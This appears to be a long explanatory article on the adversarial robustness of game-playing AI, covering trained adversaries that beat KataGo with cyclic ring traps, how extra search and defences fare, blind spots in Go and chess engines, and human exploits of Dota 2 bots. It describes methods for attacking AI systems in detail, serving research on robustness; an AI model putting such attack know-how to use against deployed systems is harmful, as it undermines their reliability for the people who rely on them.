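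In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the best response is paper, so the method adds paper. The equilibrium is then to play paper every time, so the method adds scissors, which beats paper. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response to that does better than break even, so the process stops.

In Go, the method could in principle find the cyclic attack as a best response and then train the AI to defend against it. But its guarantee depends on finding true best responses, and the loop's fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries show that learned responses can fall far short of the best ones.

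The evidence from other games is discouraging. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods over more than 7,000 runs in five large games, calculating exploitability exactly. Methods from PSRO's family did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning with a well-chosen general-purpose algorithm. Several of these researchers also develop simpler rivals to PSRO, but they released their exploitability code, so others can check the comparison.

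*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is slightly more favourable, finding that PSRO and league training, in which agents play a varied pool of opponents, can make a player somewhat more robust. But a newly trained exploiter eventually beat the players trained with every method. The gains also look small relative to the noise. On one side of the game, league training cut the exploitability score from 0.96 to 0.94, with error margins of 0.03 or more.

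### DeepNash and its successor

DeepNash is DeepMind's engine for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of each other's pieces. In such games, as in rock-paper-scissors, ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without converging. DeepNash adds a penalty for straying too far from a reference strategy, which lets learning converge. It then makes the resulting strategy the new reference and repeats the process, moving closer to an equilibrium.

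DeepNash did not reach the level of the best humans, but Ataraxos, a later engine with a related approach, did. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. Its training starts with strong penalties and large updates, then reduces both. When the researchers relaxed the penalties too quickly, the engine's play lost its variety and often became easy to exploit.

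Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The researchers told Niemeijer that it wouldn't adapt to him, gave him time to prepare between games, and paid him extra for wins and draws. This gave him the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses.

That is a better test than a normal match, but much weaker than a trained adversary. Twenty games is far fewer than the million or so that the original Go adversary played, and human experts failed to find KataGo's weakness in years of practice. The method may also solve a different problem, because Stratego players must keep their opponents guessing, while KataGo loses by misjudging fully visible positions. The penalties might help a Go engine explore more unusual play, but no direct evidence shows that this would lead it to rings.

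### Defences that update during play

All these defences leave the engine fixed once training ends. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the engine could instead keep learning while people play it, or that its operator could watch for a player who seems to be testing the same weakness repeatedly.

Defending took less compute than attacking, which supports this idea. A victim needed between 8 and 85 GPU-days to learn to beat an adversary that had taken hundreds of GPU-days to train. If the defender sees the attacker's practice games, it can respond long before the attack is finished, and the attacker has to start adapting again.

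The defender may never see the games used to train an adversary. KataGo's weights are public, so anyone can train an adversary against a private copy and use it only when it is ready. The engine would then start learning from the attack only after its first losses, which is fine for a server that hosts thousands of games but too late if a single loss matters. An attacker could also make a constantly learning engine worse by feeding it misleading games.

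An engine can also adapt without changing its weights, by taking earlier games against the same opponent as input. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does this in two very small versions of poker. The agent reads the history of previous hands, wins more from opponents with fixed flaws, and remains competitive against equilibrium strategies. The flawed opponents were hand-written programs that did nothing to mislead it. A Go engine built this way might recognise a second cyclic attack after losing to the first, but only if its training had taught it to adapt to that kind of loss.

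## More search at play time

An operator can also let an engine search longer before each move without changing its network. Unlimited search would be a complete defence, because the engine could follow every line to the end of the game, where the rules, rather than the network's estimates, determine the winner. Real searches stop far short of that, so how much they help depends on how many moves pass before the network's mistake becomes visible.

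### Why search is slow to detect a doomed ring

A search can detect the pass attack by looking just two moves ahead. If KataGo passes and the adversary passes in reply, the game ends, so the search gets the real result instead of an estimate. Wang and colleagues found that the pass adversary couldn't exploit the 2022 network when the network used 32 or more visits.

A ring gives much less warning, because KataGo's value output usually stays above 99% until just before the capture. The search's average values start to fall only when the search reaches the capture or the last few moves before it.

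The search also has to rule out KataGo's possible defences. To show that a move loses, it needs only one good continuation for the adversary, but it must refute every reply by KataGo that looks promising. Suppose KataGo has ten such replies at each of its turns. Counting both players' moves, the work grows like this:

| Moves from KataGo's mistake to the capture | KataGo's turns in between | Lines to refute |
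|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 7 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 4 | 10,000 |

KataGo can need many visits to explore each line, because the network overrates KataGo's position for most of the line and may give the adversary's best moves a low probability. In this example, ten times as much search lets KataGo detect a trap only two moves deeper. A real search is less regular, but the example shows why extra visits help only gradually.

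### From 4,096 visits to ten million

The original adversary's win rate against the 2022 network falls as KataGo searches more, but it stays above 50% even at 10 million visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96% to 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |

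The drop between 4,096 and one million visits is too large to be due to chance. The last two rows have too few games to show whether the further drop is real.

KataGo also ran 10 search threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million, so that the games would finish in a reasonable time. For a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make an engine weaker, because walks that run at the same time can't use one another's results. KataGo might therefore have played somewhat better with ten million visits on a single thread.

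*Adversarial policies in Go* shows eight of the games at ten million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

### Whether KataGo judges the positions better

The adversary's win rate could fall as KataGo searches more even if KataGo's judgement of rings doesn't improve. Wang and colleagues give three possible reasons. The adversary plans its moves as if KataGo played without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. A KataGo with ten million visits also plays differently from the opponents in the adversary's training, which never used more than 131,072. Finally, deeper search might make KataGo build fewer rings. The researchers compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at identifying them.

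The researchers dealt with some of these problems by testing KataGo on fixed positions from ten games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against KataGo with 1,600 visits. In each game, a Go expert on the team found the last position where KataGo could still have won. The expert chose games where this position had clearly right and wrong moves. The researchers recorded which move KataGo ranked first as they gave it more visits.

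| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, typically by making a threat the adversary has to answer. This test doesn't involve the adversary, so the improvement must come from KataGo's own search. But KataGo needed about 300 times its original number of visits to find a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

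Positions from the finished adversary's games are harder for KataGo to solve. The researchers took five positions from random games that the adversary had won when KataGo used one million visits, again choosing the point where KataGo had its last chance to win. They gave KataGo a billion visits for each position, which they estimate is around a hundred times what engines use in typical computer tournaments. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

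These positions were bound to be hard because they came from games KataGo had already lost with a million visits. An engine that used a billion visits from the first move might avoid some of them. But it would have to look even further ahead to detect the same danger sooner, because the capture is more moves away at KataGo's earlier chances than at its last one.

### Deeper traps

The two sets of positions seemed to differ in how long the adversary took to capture the ring after KataGo's mistake. To check this, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 25 of the adversary's wins from each of two matches, one between the earlier adversary and KataGo with 1,600 visits, and the other between the finished adversary and KataGo with ten million. They replaced one game because it contained an unusually complicated ko fight.

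In the first match, the fastest possible capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, counting any delaying moves that KataGo actually made. In the second match, the average was 8.4 moves. If the two matches had the same true average, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

Six of the traps in the first match were only three moves deep, while all those in the second were at least five. The researchers tested the six short traps with more search. KataGo solved none of them with 5,000 visits, two with 50,000, and five with 500,000. It still missed the last one at a million visits but solved it at 2.5 million. Traps this short leave KataGo only one turn between its mistake and the capture, so the network must be steering the search very strongly away from the right moves.

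The adversary probably learned to set deeper traps because its later training opponents searched more. Its training history supports this. For nearly 500 million of its 545 million training steps, it struggled against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Its wins at that level seemed to need traps at least three moves deep, and many of its traps were shallower. Towards the end of training, its traps became deeper and it started to win consistently.

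The comparison of averages is weaker evidence, because both the adversary and KataGo's search differed between the two matches. A KataGo with ten million visits will also detect more of the short traps, so the adversary's remaining wins will come mostly from deep ones. The researchers think this effect must be small, since the adversary won about three quarters of these games, but it could matter more than they suggest. If the search had caught the shallowest quarter of the traps, the average depth of the rest would rise by a little over one move, which is more than half of the difference they found.

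### How much search should help

Extra search makes an engine stronger against almost any opponent, so an attacker's falling win rate needs a baseline for comparison. For inference-compute robustness, Tseng and colleagues use a copy of the victim with a fixed amount of search.

Their strongest adversaries stay above this baseline against every defended network, so a victim needs more search to beat them than to beat itself. The gift and atari attacks become less effective much faster as search increases, so by this definition the defended networks are fairly robust to them.

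Elo points make it easier to compare results at different numbers of visits. An adversary that wins a share *p* of its games has an Elo lead of

400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Against the December 2023 network, for example, the continuous adversary's win rate falls from 65% to 27% when KataGo searches 16 times as much. The adversary goes from 108 Elo points ahead to 173 behind, a loss of about 280 points, or roughly 230 for every tenfold increase in search. The last column gives this rate for each pair of results.

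| Victim | Adversary | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | Elo lost per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | original | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10,000,000 | 140 |
| May 2023 network | original, trained further | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 180 |
| December 2023 network | continuous | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 230 |
| May 2024 network | big | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 120 |
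| Final victim of the nine rounds | ninth | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 100 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 890 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | stall | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 1,010 |

The 2022 network's estimated ratings give a rough baseline in the same units. The network is rated about 4,500 with 512 visits and 5,124 with 4,096, a gain of about 690 points per tenfold increase in visits. The gains seem to shrink as visits increase. For an older KataGo network, Wang and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or about 490 per tenfold increase.

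The first five adversaries in the table therefore lose strength much more slowly than an ordinary opponent would, while the atari and stall adversaries lose it faster. The exact rates are uncertain because the May 2023 result at 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games, and small errors in a win rate of 4% or 5% change the Elo figure a lot. Nobody has measured how much KataGo gains in ordinary play at ten million visits, so the comparison is least reliable for the 2022 network. But the gap between the two groups is too wide for these problems to explain.

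The final victim of the nine rounds gains least from search against the ninth adversary, so its good results against the atari and stall attacks don't count for much under the definition.

The rate can also depend as much on the attack as on the network. The big adversary won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary, even though the big adversary never trained against that network. If the researchers had tested only the big adversary, extra search would probably have looked less useful for that network.

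### Why some attacks survive deep search

The amount of search in training doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of later attacks. All five adversaries, from the continuous to the stall, trained against victims that used at most about a thousand visits. Three of them still win many games when the victim uses 65,536 visits, while the other two have almost stopped winning by 4,096.

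Tseng and colleagues suggest that the successful adversaries may have had more training compute or a better starting point. The continuous and ninth adversaries developed from earlier adversaries that could already beat an opponent using deep search, and they played several intermediate versions of their victims during training. The atari and gift adversaries started from a checkpoint that could beat KataGo only when it played without search.

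This explanation has exceptions. The stall adversary was trained starting from the finished original adversary, which beats the 2022 network at ten million visits, but the stall adversary's attack fails at 4,096 visits. The big adversary's curriculum was about as simple as the stall adversary's, yet its attack still works with more search. Chance may strongly influence which kind of attack an adversary finds first and then refines.

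### The adversary's own search

The adversaries normally use 600 visits per move, more than the 512 that the victims had in some of these tests. The gift, atari and stall adversaries' results might therefore be due to searching more than their opponents.

Tseng and colleagues checked this by keeping the victims at 512 visits and reducing the adversaries' search. With 64 visits, an eighth as many as the victims, the three adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of games, and the stall adversary did as well as it had with 600. With no search, the three adversaries won only between 13% and 29%.

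The original adversary, which plays best with 128 to 600 visits, needs even less search relative to its opponent. KataGo still lost most of the games when it used ten million visits, nearly 17,000 times as many as the adversary.

Predicting KataGo's moves more accurately can help the adversary when KataGo searches deeply. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine. In five of those losses, it had trapped a ring and was winning, but then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. Wang and colleagues replayed the adversary's decision in these five positions, this time letting it simulate some of KataGo's search.

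The adversary found the right move in two of the five positions when it simulated 10 visits per KataGo turn, in three when it simulated 100, and in all five only when it simulated 100,000. Simulating 100 visits per turn would add about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, which is small compared with KataGo's million.

If the adversary had won the three games that 100 simulated visits fixed, its win rate would have been 88% instead of 82%. Some of the apparent benefit of deeper search therefore comes from the adversary's poor predictions, not from KataGo playing better. The researchers also tested simulated search in full games, using a less trained adversary against KataGo with 8,192 visits. The adversary's win rate tended to rise with more simulated search, but unevenly, and each setting had only 48 games.

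### What extra search costs each side

At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The shortest of the eight published games at that setting lasted 306 moves, so KataGo would have needed more than six days on such a machine to play its 153 moves. By comparison, ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits when it beat four leading professionals.

Extra search also increases the compute needed to train attacks. Tseng and colleagues report that quadrupling the victim's search to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the compute needed for the atari attack, which then stopped improving.

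An attacker doesn't always have to train against as much search as the victim will use, though. The big adversary trained against the May 2024 network at no more than 1,024 visits and still won 56% of games when that network used 65,536. Raising KataGo's search from 512 visits to several thousand should stop most wins by the atari and stall attacks. But the strongest cyclic attacks in these tests still won between 27% and 56% of games at 65,536 visits, and no one has found a practical amount of search that stops them.

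## Blind spots in chess engines, and others in Go

The adversaries described so far started from an empty board and had to bring about the positions that KataGo misjudged. Researchers and players have found other blind spots more directly, by altering positions from recorded games or composing positions that engines are likely to get wrong. Such positions can show that an engine's judgement is unreliable, but they only become exploits if an opponent can reach them by legal moves against an engine that is trying to win. Most of the evidence about chess engines is weaker because it comes from altered or composed positions, which makes chess hard to compare with Go.

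### Extra stones in a Go position

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, altered positions from recorded Go games by adding either one stone of each colour, or one stone and a pass by the other player. They placed the stones in settled territory, where the stones should gain nothing.

The researchers used KataGo with 800 visits to judge the positions. They counted an added stone as meaningless if it changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points compared with a pass. Because KataGo might make the same mistake as the program being tested, they also made it consider the best move from the original position.

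An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to check. Two shortcuts made the search more than 100 times faster in most cases:

1. The method works backwards from the end of the game. A stone that gains something late in a game would probably have gained something earlier too, so the method doesn't test it again in earlier positions.
2. The target engine evaluates each altered position first. The examiner looks at it only if the target's output has changed a lot, which rules out more than 99% of candidates.

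The table shows KataGo's results on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. A losing move lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points, and a wrong estimate was off by at least that much.

| KataGo's visits | Losing move, one added stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Wrong estimate, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
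| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

These figures are the percentage of games in which the attack worked at least once. For KataGo, 13 of the 19 games (68%) contained at least one position where extra stones made it blunder, so 68% is not the share of altered positions that it misplays.

In one example, Black should play at E1 to kill a large group of white stones. After the researchers added two stones elsewhere, KataGo with 50 visits instead played at E11, a much less valuable move that saved four of its own stones.

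Three amateur players checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90 cases, and accepted the other ten after some discussion. They could always see that the engine's new move was bad when it had played without search, but only 70% of the time when it had searched.

The networks seem vulnerable partly because they give too much weight to the most recent move. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy output over two versions of the same position that differed in which move came last. Without search, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% when it added one stone, and from 100% to 89% when it added up to two.

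Wang and colleagues object that KataGo would have had to choose one of the added moves itself. This also applies to the version with one stone, because the other player has to pass. The objection holds for attacks during a game, and Lan and colleagues concede that they couldn't steer an engine into these positions. But people also use engines to analyse positions the engine didn't choose, and there the errors matter. The test also used little search, probably too little for KataGo to be superhuman.

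### A Go problem from 1713

Some composed Go problems are also too hard for ordinary engines. The best known is number 120 in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection Inoue Dosetsu Inseki composed in 1713 for the strongest students of his school. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes the problem's enormous trades, capturing races with no margin for error, and early choices whose effects can appear 100 moves later.

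KataGo's developers trained a special network on Igo Hatsuyoron problem 120. The release note, KataGo's *Igo Hatsuyoron 120 Special Net*, warned users not to trust the network's predicted score on this problem and advised them to change komi and watch the estimated winning chance instead.

In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Friday9i announced the result of a later, longer attempt: 11 months of training, with help from Wu and from an expert on the problem who supplied many positions. According to the website *Igo Hatsuyôron 120*, KataGo found its best line in less than four months, and seven more months of training didn't change it. The line lasts 205 moves and leaves White one point ahead, although the traditional task is for Black to win. The site calls the problem "potentially" solved because KataGo may still have missed a crucial move.

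An older page on the same site, *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019)*, compares a Go engine to a patient who remembers the distant past but can't form new memories. The engine can search an unfamiliar position, but what it finds in one variation doesn't improve its judgement of the next. Special training overcomes this limitation for one problem at a time, much as training on cyclic positions helped KataGo with particular kinds of ring.

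Wu discusses circular groups and problem 120 as weak points of Go engines in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. An amateur can save a circular group that KataGo loses, but human experts spent years on problem 120 without settling it, so an engine that fails there hasn't made a mistake that a person would avoid.

### Testing a chess engine for consistency

Researchers most often test two chess engines, Leela Chess Zero (Leela) and Stockfish. Leela follows AlphaZero's design. Stockfish uses a different search, which examines far more positions and evaluates each one much more quickly.

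Humans can't check most of the evaluations that these engines make. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead tested whether the evaluations agreed with one another. They used four checks:

- **Mirroring:** if the two players swap positions, the evaluation should stay the same for the player to move.
- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, making it should not change who is winning.
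- **Recommended move:** the evaluation should hardly change after the engine's own preferred move.
- **Rotation and reflection:** pawns can only move in one direction, but on a board without pawns or castling, turning or reflecting the board changes nothing.

Leela searched with 400 visits. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 separates an even game from one where a player's expected score is 75%.

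| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Mirroring probably causes so few problems because engines of this type represent the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input for both positions.

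The researchers generated the rotated boards at random, giving each side the same four pieces, including the king. But the forced-move and recommended-move checks used unaltered positions from master games, so an engine could encounter them in play. In about 120 of these positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move. In one, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that let White force checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

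More search steadily reduced inconsistencies. The share of recommended moves that changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 was 11.2% without search, 0.2% with 400 visits and 0.03% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 visits cut inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to about 7, depending on their size.

An attacker would choose positions deliberately, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for inconsistent ones. It kept the pawnless boards on which Leela's evaluations were most inconsistent, then combined and altered them to produce new ones. With 1,600 visits, the share of positions whose evaluations differed by more than 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. However, the algorithm could place pieces anywhere, while an opponent has to reach a position by playing moves.

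Stockfish 15.1 made similar errors. When it used its neural network, rotating or reflecting the board changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of positions. Stockfish rates positions as certain wins or losses much more readily than Leela does, which exaggerates the differences, so this result doesn't show that Stockfish is less consistent.

### Fortresses and the Penrose position

Chess engines have a more systematic weakness in fortresses, which are defensive positions that the stronger side can't break into even with many extra pieces. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed an extreme example as a test of how human and computer thinking differ. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, used it and many variations to test AlphaZero. White is to move in this position:

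| Piece | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | e2 | a6 |
| Queen | none | a5 |
| Rooks | none | a4, b5 |
| Bishops | none | e5, f4, g3 |
| Pawns | a2, b3, c4, c6 | a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, which is worth about 29 pawns by the usual count. The position is still a draw, and a person can see why without calculating long variations:

1. Black's queen and rooks can't move, because Black's own king and pawns and White's pawns surround them.
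2. Black's king can't move either. The only empty square next to it is b7, which White's pawn on c6 attacks.
3. All of Black's pawns are blocked, so only the bishops can move.
4. The three bishops are on dark squares and can never attack a light one. White's king and pawns are all on light squares.
5. White can therefore move the king diagonally from one light square to another for as long as the game lasts. The game is a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

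White can capture either rook with a pawn, but doing so would free Black's trapped pieces and lose the game. The only other legal pawn move, from c6 to c7, also loses.

An engine has trouble here because Black's extra pieces normally guarantee a win. Searching ahead helps little, because the draw may be 100 single moves away, the bishops have many squares to choose from, and each position the search reaches before the draw looks as good for Black as the last. A search can expose a doomed ring by looking several moves ahead to a sudden capture, but to identify a fortress it has to establish that Black can never make progress.

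The variations support this explanation. Zahavy and colleagues found that Stockfish recognised the draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two, although the second bishop doesn't change the result. They based this on a web version of Stockfish, which doesn't play at full strength.

The Penrose position was composed, and a player is very unlikely to face three bishops on the same colour in a real game. Simpler fortresses do occur, and Zahavy and colleagues include one from a game in which a player sacrificed a rook to build an impregnable position. They also describe an earlier study by grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, in which the best Leela network did not solve all the fortresses with a million visits. Often its search had barely explored the right move, and sometimes it played the right move but misevaluated the position.

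### A team of AlphaZero players

Zahavy and colleagues hoped that engines with different habits would have different blind spots. They trained a single network to play as ten players, with an extra input that selected the player. Nine of the players received a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from the others. The tenth, the main player, was trained only to win. Together, the ten played as many training games as one ordinary AlphaZero.

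The team was tested on 53 positions, mostly fortresses and variations on two Penrose positions, where an engine had to judge the result correctly, and on 200 difficult puzzles from computer-chess enthusiasts. AlphaZero and the team searched each position with 100 million visits, which takes about 20 minutes, the time given to the other engines.

| Engine | Penrose and fortress positions | Enthusiasts' puzzles |
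|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlphaZero | 45% | 66% |
| Team's main player | 50% | 68% |
| Team, with a rule for choosing one answer | 50% | 78% |
| Team, if any player is right | 55% | 84% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% | 88% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58% | 88% |

The team solved two Penrose positions that ordinary AlphaZero couldn't. But variety among the players helped much more with the enthusiasts' puzzles than with fortresses, where the team did no better than its main player when it had to choose a single answer. The last row of the team's results is an upper limit, since it assumes someone already knows which player is right. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, still misjudged about two in five of these positions.

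Training on the positions worked far better. After training in which half its self-play games began from test positions, with no solutions provided, AlphaZero judged 96% of the Penrose and fortress set correctly. A comparable AlphaZero without this practice got only 3.64% right. The 3.64% figure needs some caution, because a longer-trained AlphaZero scored 41% with the same amount of search.

The researchers then held back 17 positions from training. AlphaZero got 15 right when these were variations of positions in the training set, but only 2 when they were the best-known Penrose position and its variations, and it had trained only on the other positions. It had learned to judge particular blocked positions without learning what makes a position blocked. Similarly, training KataGo on rings protected it better against familiar rings than against new ones.

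Penrose has argued that human creativity isn't entirely algorithmic. AlphaZero's success after practice shows that ordinary computation is enough to judge these positions, although its failure on unfamiliar ones shows that engines and people still handle them differently.

Another composed problem shows how an engine's policy output can lead its search to miss a win. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a forced checkmate that begins with a knight check and later gives up more material. Leela spent only 7.4% of its search on the winning first move and never found the mate, even with extensive computing. Stockfish found it after examining about 500 million positions. Leela's selective search usually saves a lot of computation, but here it had to reach the end of the mating sequence before the sacrifices were evaluated as worthwhile.

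### Weaknesses that opponents have exploited

Human players once beat chess engines regularly by aiming for positions the engines evaluated badly. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played Rybka, then the top engine. He closed the position so that neither side could make progress, offered sacrifices, and waited for Rybka to take excessive risks to win. It eventually lost. An opponent could bring about this kind of position in a game, unlike the Penrose position.

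A shallow search also misled Vladimir Kramnik in the 2004 world championship. He had prepared a line that his engine evaluated as winning, but his opponent, Peter Leko, had let an engine search further and saw that his own mating attack would come first. Today's engines solve that position easily, and Zahavy and colleagues write that successful anti-computer play has become rarer as engines have improved. More recently, Nakamura used similar tactics against an engine called Mittens, but only drew.

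There seems to be no published adversary that reliably beats Stockfish or Leela from the normal starting position. The closest experiment is in *Approximate Exploitability*, which describes training adversaries against the chess and Go versions of the team's own AlphaZero. Even complete success against the chess version wouldn't show that the method works on Stockfish and Leela, the two strongest public engines.

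The published tests also don't establish how the 2025 and 2026 versions of Stockfish and Leela handle fortresses, because the newest versions of Stockfish and its relatives they include are Stockfish 15.1 and Crystal 4.1. Newer engines may do better because of stronger networks or deeper search, but AlphaZero's results suggest that this would need testing on positions unlike those the engines trained on.

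### Whether chess is less exploitable than Go

Draws affect what counts as an exploit. If a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of chess is one half, whatever the result of perfect play. An adversary that builds a fortress and draws every game also scores one half, so the lower bound it gives on the engine's exploitability is zero. The engine may have evaluated its position as winning in every game, but it still scored as much as a perfect player is guaranteed to score.

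To raise the bound, the adversary has to win games. If it wins 10% and draws the rest, it scores 0.55, and the bound is 0.05. Go with a half-point komi has no draws, so an engine that misjudges one large group often loses the whole game. This part of the comparison follows from the rules and the definition, regardless of how the engines work.

The other explanations are conjectures. One is that search detects threats more easily in chess because there are fewer moves to consider. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, while Lan and colleagues put the average in Go at about 150. That gives about 1.5 million possible sequences of four moves in chess and 506 million in Go. However, neither Leela nor KataGo searches every sequence. Some of the traps that beat KataGo were only a few moves deep, and it missed them because its network directed the search elsewhere. Stockfish's broader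 search may protect it from such errors, as it did in the checkmate problem, but a single problem is weak evidence.

Board size may matter too. The cyclic adversary builds rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and a chessboard is 8 by 8. Chess may give an opponent less room to prepare something large while the engine plays elsewhere.

A chess adversary would also have to avoid losing before its exploit worked. In Go, the cyclic adversary can fall far behind over most of the board and still win by capturing one huge group. A chess player who gives away pieces soon has too few left to attack with, and checkmate ends the game immediately. A chess exploit might therefore require fairly good play throughout, which would make it harder to find for an adversary whose training starts from random play, though nobody seems to have tested this.

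Zahavy and colleagues suggest that chess may be transitive, meaning that its players don't form loops in which each beats the next. They say this could explain why more elaborate ways of choosing training opponents didn't improve their team. They also cite a study of more than a billion human games that found the most variety among mid-level players, which fits the spinning-top model. But these players, like those in the Xiangqi data, weren't training to beat one fixed opponent.

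Leela's weights are public, so researchers could attack it with the same kind of victim-play that exposed KataGo's weaknesses. A failed attack would prove little, but if a player that loses to ordinary amateurs beat Leela in even a modest share of games, that would be strong evidence that the problem isn't limited to Go.

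## Human exploits of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

The video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II offer a test outside board games because many people have played against strong AIs in them, and some were looking for exploits. In both games, players act in real time instead of taking turns, and each side sees only the parts of the map near its own units.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, who earns gold to buy items. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes. A team wins by destroying the other side's main building, the Ancient. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies from one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg). A player who loses every building loses the game.

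OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, chose actions directly from a neural network without a tree search, as KataGo does when its search is turned off.

### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI started with a simpler form of Dota 2 in which one hero faces another. In August 2017 its bot beat the professional Arteezy 10–0. It also beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0, and he called the bot unbeatable.

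OpenAI also set the bot up at The International, the game's world championship, where visitors played more than 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means they could think of. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three methods that worked:

- **Creep pulling.** The player got the bot's creeps to give chase as soon as they appeared, then did the same with each new group. Eventually dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's undefended tower fell.
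- **A fast start.** The player bought two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made their hero much faster than the bot's. This allowed an early kill, but the player then had to use the lead to get another.
- **Early spells.** The player hit the bot with three to five damaging spells in quick succession at the start of the game. Only very skilled players managed this.

Creep pulling most resembles the attacks on KataGo, since it relies on odd behaviour that the bot couldn't counter. The early spells look more like good play. OpenAI's post doesn't include the number of games visitors won, so it is unclear how reliable these methods were.

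A professional player, Pajkatt, had already won a game by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played anyone who had a wand that early. OpenAI added this purchase to the item choices used in training. It expected similar changes to fix the visitors' exploits, but thought the five-on-five game would need a system that could handle situations it had never seen.

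Self-play corrected one weakness that week. A new version of the bot had learned to bait its copies into attacking too aggressively, so it kept losing health at the start of its games, which looked like a fault. With more training, the copies learned to counter the bait, and the problem went away. Self-play could find and fix this weakness because the bot was already using the trick against itself, but the wand wasn't on its list, so it never tried one early.

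### OpenAI Five and the world champions

OpenAI Five played five-a-side Dota 2 with some restrictions. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and items that let one player control several units were unavailable (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Hand-written code decided the order in which the heroes bought items and controlled the courier that delivered them.

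The network started with random weights and played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The researchers varied the heroes and the items the heroes bought so that training included more unusual situations.

An early version of OpenAI Five lost to professionals at The International in 2018. OpenAI kept training the system, and by April 2019 it had used eight times as much training compute. OpenAI (2019) reports that the new version won 99.9% of games against the 2018 one, though the comparison favours the new version because the older one had trained under different game rules.

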